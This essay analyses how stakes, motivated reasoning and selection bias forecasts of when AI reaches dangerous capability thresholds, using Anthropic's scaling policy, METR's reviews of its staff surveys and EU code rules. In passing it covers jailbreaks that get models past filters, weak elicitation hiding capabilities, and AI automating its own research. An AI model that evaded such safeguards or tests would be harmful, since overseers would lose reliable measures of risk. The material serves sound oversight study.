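# Incentives and motivated bias in forecasting when AI reaches dangerous capabilities

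## Capability thresholds and why their timing matters

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of when AI will become able to do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by taking over the research that produces stronger AI. Companies that build AI models, groups that campaign for or against regulation, and outside organisations that test models all make such forecasts. Nearly all of them have a stake in the answer, since a date that people believe may speed up a law, delay a product or attract a grant. A forecaster who stands to gain from a date may still be right about it. Distinguishing a motive from a mistake requires some idea of exactly what people are forecasting and what happens when they are wrong.

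Forecasters usually try to predict when a model will cross a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which its developer should have stronger safeguards in place. Developers set out their thresholds and the matching safeguards in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was the first to publish such a policy, in September 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, and GovAI cautions that Anthropic's reports under it rest largely on the company's own account of itself.

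### How a policy ties thresholds to safeguards

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For the higher one, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the world-leading specialist whom a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

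At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters that read requests and answers and block dangerous exchanges, vetting users it exempts from those filters, paying outsiders who find ways around them, and protecting the model from theft. At the higher threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and share what it learns about specific dangers with policymakers.

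A threshold determination is a developer's formal judgement about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that they had crossed the lower biological threshold but not the higher one. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that the stricter filters also block some harmless work, so a determination can hinder honest biologists as well as attackers.

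Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research because it worries that models able to do its researchers' work could improve AI so quickly that all the other dangers arrive close together. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace every research scientist and engineer at the company for no more than about five times the cost. It can also cross through "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest extended pace it has recorded without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to steepen further.

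Doubling the rate of progress here means making two ordinary years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used to train a model and the efficiency of the algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

Once it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical internal AI development, fund ambitious security research, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It does not promise to stop, and since a rewrite in February 2026, which Anthropic attributed to a collective action problem among developers, it firmly commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

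### What the tests measure

A model's score on a test of dangerous ability depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw that ability out. Testers may prompt the model to reason step by step, give it tools, or let it make many attempts and keep the best. A careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, and rarely stronger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

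Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by setting two groups the same task and giving the model to only one. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The result depends heavily on what the group without the model may use, because ordinary tools keep improving. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

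Even with good elicitation and a clean measure of uplift, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly help". In February 2026 it wrote that its AI research threshold at the time was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then reworded the new policy's version of that threshold in April and again in July. Forecasters are therefore predicting when AI will meet a standard that is partly a matter of opinion and sometimes changes. They can disagree honestly about the date, and a stake in the answer can bias their forecasts without anyone noticing.

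### Where forecasts come in

Developers can't wait for a bad test result before starting on safeguards, because safeguards take months to build. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its filters) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a target date of 1 January 2027 and completion on 6 October 2026, seven and a half months after the company set the goal. New models arrive faster than that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A developer therefore has to guess what its models will be able to do several releases from now when it chooses which safeguards to start on.

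That plan finished early, which mattered because jailbreak-finding of this standard is among the safeguards that Anthropic attached to the automated research threshold, and on 10 November the company declared that it had met the threshold. If the work had run to its target date, it would have finished seven weeks after that declaration. As Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, on 30 November the company also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

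The declaration of 10 November was itself a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes it from an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, the company had concluded, with some doubt, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research. These positions are compatible because the policy allows for a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

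Such a rule makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores reveal it, so a developer that waited for proof would act late. The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or when it expects them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and Zinner notes that what they could not share included forecasts for future models.

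Legislators and funders also need to know when dangerous capabilities might arrive, and they have no frontier models of their own to examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a self-reinforcing loop. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is both a developer and an advocate. The urgency of such a law depends on how near the loop is. People outside the companies have reason to rely on someone else's forecast when they vote on the law or decide which safety research to fund first.

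*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) contains one such forecast. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had neither worked on the Anthropic assessment nor seen its redacted parts. The argument starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That improvement comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. If the acceleration feeds on itself, what Cotra calls the naive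 extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. No step is absurd, but a reader who thinks experiments matter more than labour, or that ideas will run out sooner, can use the same reasoning and reach a quite different date.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models includes a forecasting requirement. Developers can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Their frameworks must then include "estimates of timelines" for when they reasonably foresee having a model that goes beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". ("Systemic risk" is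 the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models.) An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

These estimates go to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, which receives the framework unredacted within five business days of its confirmation. Neither the measure requiring the estimates nor the one requiring developers to share them with the AI Office obliges developers to publish them. A signatory that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must take measures before it goes ahead, which gives it a reason to prefer a distant date. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is hard to judge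 unless somebody compares old estimates with what happened.

### Who pays for a wrong date

A forecast is too early if the capability arrives after the predicted date, and too late if it arrives before. The two errors harm different people.

| | Forecast too early | Forecast too late |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays for safeguards before it needs them, turns away harmless users, and may hold back a product while rivals sell theirs | Has a model ready without the safeguards, and must either pause or release it anyway and take the blame for any harm |
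| Advocate | Loses credibility when the date passes, or has won rules that fit the danger badly | If in favour of regulation, has no law in place in time; if against, is on record as having called the danger remote |
| Tester | Has spent scarce staff on an ability that is not there, and looks alarmist to the developers whose models it needs | Has no suitable test ready, or has passed a dangerous model and loses its name for reliability |
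| Public | Waits longer for useful tools, or gets them with parts blocked | Suffers the harm itself |

These entries follow from how the policies work, but they don't show how large each effect is. The developer's costs from an early forecast are probably more predictable, because they arrive soon and appear in its own accounts. The worst harm from a late forecast may never happen, and if it does, it falls mostly on the public. A developer that considered only its own costs might therefore tolerate late forecasts more readily than the public would like. How far any real developer reasons this way is a separate question, and having to pause releases is also expensive.

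### Scatter, shared error and bias

Forecasts also go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with who pays. A simple way to see this is to break a forecast into parts:

forecast date = true date + shared error + effect of a stake + scatter

Scatter is error that falls on either side of the truth. Analysts can produce a lot of it from one set of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Averaging reduces scatter. If individual forecasts are typically off by 12 months and their errors are independent, the average of 16 forecasts is typically off by 12/√16, or 3 months.

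Averaging forecasts does not remove errors that push all forecasters in the same direction. If they all rely on benchmarks that lag behind the research, they will all tend to notice an acceleration late, whatever their interests. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had missed a significant acceleration until after it happened, even though no one had a better view of the data.

Critics who call a forecast self-interested are alleging a directional bias linked to a stake. Such a bias moves forecasters towards the date that benefits them, so it widens the gap between people with opposite stakes. Suppose a capability is really 24 months away. Forecasters with no stake say 30 months on average, those who benefit from a distant date say 36, and those who benefit from a near one say 27. All three groups share an error of six months, and the stakes add six months for one camp and subtract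 three for the other. The camp that benefits from a near date is the most accurate because its bias happens to offset part of the shared error. Accuracy on a single question therefore cannot show who was biased. A gap between the camps is better evidence of bias, but far from proof, because the camps differ in other ways. Developers see unreleased models, and people who already expect danger soon are probably more likely to become campaigners.

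A dispute over Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether bias explains a gap between a developer's estimate and a reviewer's. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which kept it under the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, according to Zinner, the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. A developer that wanted to put off the threshold would err in that direction. But most of the relevant METR researchers also leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July, and Anthropic declared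 the threshold met five days after the review appeared.

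## How a stake in the date changes a forecast

A stake in the date can distort forecasts in three ways. Forecasters may state a forecast they do not believe because it benefits them (strategic misreporting). They may sincerely come to believe what suits them (motivated reasoning). Interests may also influence who becomes a forecaster and whose forecasts the public hears. This selection can make published forecasts lean one way even if no individual forecaster is biased.

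Any of these, or an honest disagreement, could produce a gap like the one between Anthropic and METR over the August risk report. The cause matters because a remedy for one may not work for another. For instance, a fine for inaccuracy may deter someone from lying, but a person who sincerely believes a wrong date will probably keep stating it.

### Strategic misreporting

Suppose a forecaster privately believes there is a probability p that some model will cross a capability threshold next year, and publicly states a probability r. The Brier score is a common penalty for inaccuracy. It is the square of the difference between r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Stating 0.7 therefore costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. On average, the forecaster expects a penalty of

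p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the forecaster states, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by stating r = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Now add a stake. Let k be the weight the forecaster puts on accuracy and b the gain from each unit of stated probability. For someone who profits when the danger seems unlikely, b is negative. The forecaster chooses r to make this as large as possible:

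br − k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

Raising r a little adds b to the gain for each unit of the increase, and 2k(r − p) to the expected penalty. At the best report these are equal, which gives

r = p + b/(2k)

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, the forecaster states 0 or 1.

Suppose a developer and a campaigner both believe the probability is 0.40, and both have k = 10. The developer wants to put off expensive safeguards and has b = −4, so it states 0.40 − 4/20 = 0.20. The campaigner wants a law passed and has b = +4, so they state 0.60, three times the developer's figure, despite holding the same belief. Each gives up 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 points of accuracy to gain 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points from the audience.

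In this model, even a small stake shifts the stated forecast slightly, because the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square and is tiny at first. The size of the shift depends on how much accuracy matters. With k = 100, the same developer would state 0.38. If nobody will ever check a forecast, only the forecaster's conscience and what the audience will believe limit the exaggeration.

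A reader who knew b and k could correct for the stake by adding the missing 0.20 back to the developer's figure. Outsiders seldom know either number, though, and if they raise every developer's forecast by the same amount, they will make the honest ones too high.

A forecaster who misreports publishes one forecast and acts on another. The best evidence of misreporting is therefore a sign that the two differ. For example, a developer that publishes a probability of 20% might give a higher one in an internal email, or set a budget for safeguards that makes sense at 40% but not at 20%. The public figure should also change soon after the stake does, and move closer to the private one when accuracy is rewarded more. A long track record is less useful for detecting misreporting, because events that the developer publicly rates at 20% would happen about 40% of the time whether it misreported or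 sincerely underestimated them.

### Precaution when the two errors cost different amounts

A forecaster can also have a respectable reason to name an early date. Suppose they must pick a single date, and that each year by which it turns out too early costs a, while each year by which it turns out too late costs c. Moving the date slightly later saves a if the capability has still not arrived by then, and costs c if it has. If F is the probability that it will have arrived, the best date is where these balance:

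a(1 − F) = cF, so F = a/(a + c)

The forecaster therefore does best by stating the a/(a + c) quantile of their beliefs, which is the date by which they think the capability will have arrived with probability a/(a + c).

Suppose a safety team and a product team both think there is a 25% chance that a model will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon within four years, a 50% chance within six and a 75% chance within eight. The safety team considers a forecast that is a year too late three times as bad as one that is a year too early (a = 1, c = 3), so it names the 25th percentile, four years. The product team reverses those weights (a = 3, c = 1) and names the 75th percentile, eight years. The gap between the forecasts comes entirely from how the teams weigh the two errors, but an outsider would take it for a disagreement about the technology.

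Both teams are honest if they explain what their dates are for. A team is being openly cautious if it plans to have safeguards ready in four years because there is a one-in-four chance of needing them by then. It misleads readers if it presents four years as its median, the date it thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Presenting eight years as a median would be just as misleading. A legislator who mistook four years for a median might add a safety margin, counting the same caution twice. Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing several percentiles or a whole distribution, which the EU's code of practice allows developers to submit.

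No one can score such dates fairly without knowing which percentile they were meant to represent. If the safety team gives 25th-percentile dates in many forecasts, the capability should arrive before the team's date about a quarter of the time. That is an excellent record, but it would look poor to a reader who took the dates for medians.

### Motivated reasoning

Many forecasters with a stake in the date may sincerely believe their forecasts, even if the stake has biased them. The psychologist Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and explained how people with the second wish can reach that conclusion in good faith. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and assemble a case they think would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they do not notice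 that the search was one-sided, or that they might have built the opposite case if they had preferred a different conclusion.

The need for a plausible case also limits how far a preference can shift a belief. In experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to think that extraversion helps academic success, and others that introversion does. People rated themselves higher on the trait they believed was helpful, and those who believed introversion was helpful were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted. But extraverts in that group still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

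Forecasters of AI capabilities probably have more latitude than that, since benchmarks conflict and thresholds are loosely worded. Kunda cites evidence that people overrate themselves more on vague traits than on precise ones, and less when researchers supply a definition. If thresholds work the same way, a stake in the date can bias a forecast more when the standard is a phrase such as "significantly help" than when it is a number. Someone hoping for a distant date might recheck every alarming test result but accept the reassuring ones, which can skew the conclusion even if each check is sound.

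In the 1970s psychologists objected that such findings could be explained without a motive. People who have usually succeeded, for example, have good reason to expect success and to blame failure on something unusual. Kunda's answer relies partly on experiments in which people changed their attitudes to match something they had just done, and did so only when they felt uneasy and had nothing else to blame the unease on. That pattern is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone. But the objection still applies to many real disputes, including those about AI, where nobody has measured anyone's unease.

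#### Mock trials

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments they ran with colleagues on mock lawsuits, which gave people opposing interests and the same evidence. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the car's driver. Both read 27 pages of material from a real Texas case. They guessed how much a judge had awarded on that evidence, with a reward for a close guess, and then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each side $5,000 in mock legal fees. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice the drivers'.

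In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the researchers then varied when participants learned their roles. According to lecture notes by Autor (2006), some knew their roles before they read the case, while others learned them only after reading it and making their guesses. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did settle less often, which suggests that much of the bias enters during the reading.

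That result is less secure than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success, because knowing their role seemed to change how much weight people gave to each side's arguments, as the original researchers had proposed. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size can't be carried over to forecasts of AI.

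In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce this bias. They had 98 business students play the same case, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side before negotiating. Without the list, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed. Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier studies, where they expected their opponent to show it but thought themselves immune. The exact figures are uncertain with only 49 pairs, but the contrast suggests that knowing about a bias may not be enough for forecasters to overcome it.

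#### A role without a reward

People can also lean towards one side without gaining anything from it. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. They worked in groups of three and were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as judge. In most classes, they had their roles for 40 minutes or less. Afterwards, over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The student judges fell in between. In two of the six semesters, half the students saw a reminder that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer", but it made no detectable difference.

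Spamann doubts that motive explains the bias, because the students remained biased after they had stepped out of their roles and had no reason to favour either side. People may instead arrange evidence into a coherent story around their starting position, and then find it hard to revise it. Kunda reports compatible findings from other research, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced several biases if they were told before seeing the evidence, but had no effect if they were told afterwards. Under either explanation, removing a forecaster's stake on the day of the forecast may be too late to remove the bias.

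Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether biased advisers were lying or sincere. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent advising each of them. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the earlier formula, k was positive and b was zero, so an agent who had only been exaggerating should have stopped. Yet sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their valuation, sellers' agents estimated about $0.9 million and buyers' agents about $0.1 million, a small part of the $7.8 million gap.

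Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gain and some the prospect of future business, but the form of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even the flat-fee agents leaned towards their clients. The experiment had only 56 agents, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of money, but it suggests that belonging to a side can be enough to bias someone's judgment. A campaigner on a fixed salary, or an AI company's employee who owns no shares, could therefore still be biased even if an early or late date would earn them nothing.

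Most of these participants were students or members of the public doing a short exercise, and professionals might be less biased. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules were ambiguous. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined that the company had hired them, and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. The difference was real but smaller than the one in the students' predictions. It is also unclear whether years in a role would deepen the bias. Spamann's students who had held their roles for five days were, if anything, less biased than those who had held them for half an hour, although the classes also differed in other ways.

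Motivated reasoning and misreporting leave different evidence. With motivated reasoning, the private forecast matches the public one or comes close to it, so confidential interviews, which might expose a liar, would mostly confirm that the forecaster believes the public forecast. Paying forecasters for accuracy after they have formed a view changes little. The bias should be largest where evidence is vague, and smaller among people who formed their view before they acquired the stake.

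### Selection

Spamann could attribute the gap to the students' roles because they were assigned to sides at random. Practising lawyers also tend to overrate their own side's chances, but they choose whom to work for and may prefer the side they already find convincing. People who forecast AI also choose their work, and this alone can tilt a field's forecasts.

Suppose that many people have thought about when a dangerous capability will arrive, and that their dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The half who expect it sooner take up AI safety research, and the rest see no urgency and do something else. The average date within the field is then earlier than the average of the whole group by

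5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4.0 years

Nobody has lied or reasoned badly. If the people who expect a later date all joined organisations that campaign against regulation, the two camps' average forecasts would be eight years apart, again without anyone being biased.

Selection is weaker in practice, because people also choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues and the city. If the correlation between expecting an early date and wanting to join is 0.5, and half the people still join, the field's average forecast is about two years earlier than the average of everyone who has considered the question. The field's average may be closer to the truth if the people who stayed out were too complacent.

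Reporters and companies also select which forecasts reach the public. A reporter who asks ten people from the original group and quotes only the earliest date will print one that is on average about 7.7 years before the group's mean. A company with several internal estimates can publish the one that suits it, and so mislead its readers even though each employee gave an honest estimate.

Researchers cannot separate selection from motivated reasoning with a single survey that compares stakes with forecasts. Employees with shares in an AI company may expect fast progress because they own the shares, or they may have taken the job because they expected fast progress. Both can be true of the same person, who arrives with an early date and then spends years among colleagues who share it. To detect selection, researchers need to know what people believed before they joined. If selection explains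 a group's early dates, its members held those dates when they arrived, and their forecasts will not move when they change jobs. Motivated reasoning implies that forecasts drift after people join.

### Interested forecasters in finance and construction

Securities analysts forecast companies' profits and advise investors on whether to buy the shares. Many work for banks that also hope to earn fees from the same companies, which gives the analysts a reason to rate them generously. In April 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by US regulators that their banking business had influenced their analysts' research. Regulators also alleged that one prominent analyst had recommended internet shares to the public while disparaging them in private emails. The analyst settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

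Emails like these are about the clearest evidence of misreporting an outsider could get, but they do not show how much of analysts' optimism is deliberate. An analyst who sincerely admired the bank's clients would publish the same ratings and leave no such emails. Selection could also explain some of the optimism, since analysts who think poorly of a company may prefer not to cover it, and investors then hear mainly from those who admire it.

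People also check long-range forecasts less than short-range ones. Financial firms collect economists' and strategists' forecasts for the next month or quarter and track who does well, but hardly anyone tracks their longer-range predictions. A stake should therefore distort long-range forecasts more. The same should apply to forecasts that place a dangerous AI capability five or ten years away.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in all, with the estimates governments had used when deciding to build. The estimates were too low in almost nine cases out of ten, and final costs averaged 28% more than estimated. Honest errors would have produced about as many overestimates as underestimates. The researchers also argued that planners would have learned from honest mistakes,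 yet the estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. They concluded that error could not explain the pattern and that lying was the best explanation.

The directional bias is hard to dispute, but its cause is open to question. According to a comment on the study in Access Magazine (2016), some people do falsify the figures, but promoters of cheap-looking projects more often sincerely believe they are honest professionals. The lack of learning is consistent with this view, because planners who can attribute each overrun to bad ground or a change of government may never find anything to correct. Babcock and colleagues similarly remark that litigants would need many disappointing verdicts before they blamed their own judgement instead of unfair judges.

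Selection could also contribute, because a low estimate helps a project win approval and governments build only the projects they approve. Suppose a government compares five projects that would each actually cost $100 million, and that honest estimates scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $77 million. If the government builds that project, it will overrun by roughly 30%, about as much as the real projects did. Governments weigh much more than cost, so selection cannot explain all of the overruns, but it would cause some even if every planner estimated honestly.

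Flyvbjerg's later paper *From Nobel Prize to project management* treats both optimism and strategic misrepresentation as causes of bad forecasts. It recommends reference class forecasting, which can be used without knowing which of the two is to blame. The method sets aside the planners' own reasoning and starts from how similar projects turned out. It was first used in project management for a tram line in Edinburgh. The method requires completed, comparable cases. Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities have few, and they would have to decide which past technologies or models count as similar. A stake in the date could easily influence that choice.

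## Developers: the cost of crossing and the gain from seeming close

A developer has incentives both to understate and to overstate how dangerous its models are. If it determines that an existing model has crossed a danger threshold, it may have to pay for safeguards or hold back a product. But when it tells investors, customers or legislators what its models will soon be able to do, an alarming forecast may help it. A developer guided only by these incentives would always say that its models were very close to the threshold but had not crossed it.

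### Pressure to say "not yet"

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the policy's February rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", as well as pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

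The pressure concerned two thresholds in the old policy. A model would cross one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme make biological or similar weapons, and the other if it could dramatically accelerate AI research. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) from hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

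Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would do much good, since some rivals would see it as an opportunity. The evidence would probably fall in a "grey zone", where a company can no longer make a good case that its model is safe but can't convince outsiders that it is dangerous, so a pause might look like a false alarm. The people deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold therefore expected a "yes" to badly damage the company for little public benefit. This tempts them more strongly than money alone would, because they can lean towards "not yet" and believe they are acting responsibly.

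Karnofsky does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. His admission of the pressure is credible partly because it is awkward for the company. But he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and used the pressure as an argument for it, which gave him a reason to describe it vividly. His assurance that it did no harm is harder to assess, because someone whose judgement had shifted without their noticing would sincerely say the same. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment similarly underestimated, by a wide margin, how much their role had biased them.

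### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The best-documented case in which this kind of pressure could have mattered is Anthropic's judgment of whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed its capability thresholds. One threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had been using to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. According to the model's system card, Anthropic asked them whether there would be more than a 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act and keep track of long tasks).

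Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a "yes", such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

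METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects that tally. One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the accurate result was that 15 people answered below 50% and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to clarify this in a revised report.

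The answers that staff could choose from were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, likewise objected that a developer has not ruled out a threshold if it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed it. When a model first crosses the threshold, few staff might put the chance above 50%.

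METR also thought the wording of Anthropic's staff survey could have nudged people towards "no". Staff could see the level of safeguards at issue in the survey's title, and they read in its opening that their answers would be a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The survey specified "modest" improvements to tools and scaffolding, but Anthropic's risk report left that word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

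METR classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It warned that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. Mowshowitz suspected that the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say "yes", though no one has produced evidence of that.

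Despite these criticisms, METR, which wrote under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) added, in a summary published on 8 May, that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It based its view partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion, although its survey could not have established it. The correct result gives little reassurance about the method, because a survey that leans towards "no" will give the right answer whenever that answer is "no".

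Less depended on this determination than on the ones Karnofsky described. Crossing the entry-level threshold required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised a report to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on difficult and subjective judgements like this one. If the follow-up was motivated, the company still made only modest use of the result. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and thought that models in the near future could well cross it.

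### One-sided checking

Nobody has to lie or press anyone for a selective follow-up to skew a result. Suppose that 4 of 16 people would truly say "yes" if they understood the question, and 12 would say "no". Each has a one-in-five chance of misreading it and giving the opposite answer. The expected number of yeses at first is

4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2 = 5.6

A researcher goes back to everyone who said "yes" and corrects any mistakes. This removes the 2.4 mistaken yeses and leaves 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 correct ones. The other 0.8 who meant "yes" are still recorded as "no", because the researcher rechecks only the "yes" answers.

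The check has reduced the count's average error from 1.6 too high to 0.8 too low. But the first count could have been wrong in either direction, while any error in the new one must be an undercount, because it can never exceed 4 no matter which misreadings occur. Although every correction was right, checking only one side has biased the count downward.

The shortfall also grows as more people come to believe that the model has crossed:

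| People who truly mean "yes" | Expected yeses at first | Expected yeses after checking only the yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 of 16 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 of 16 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 12 of 16 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

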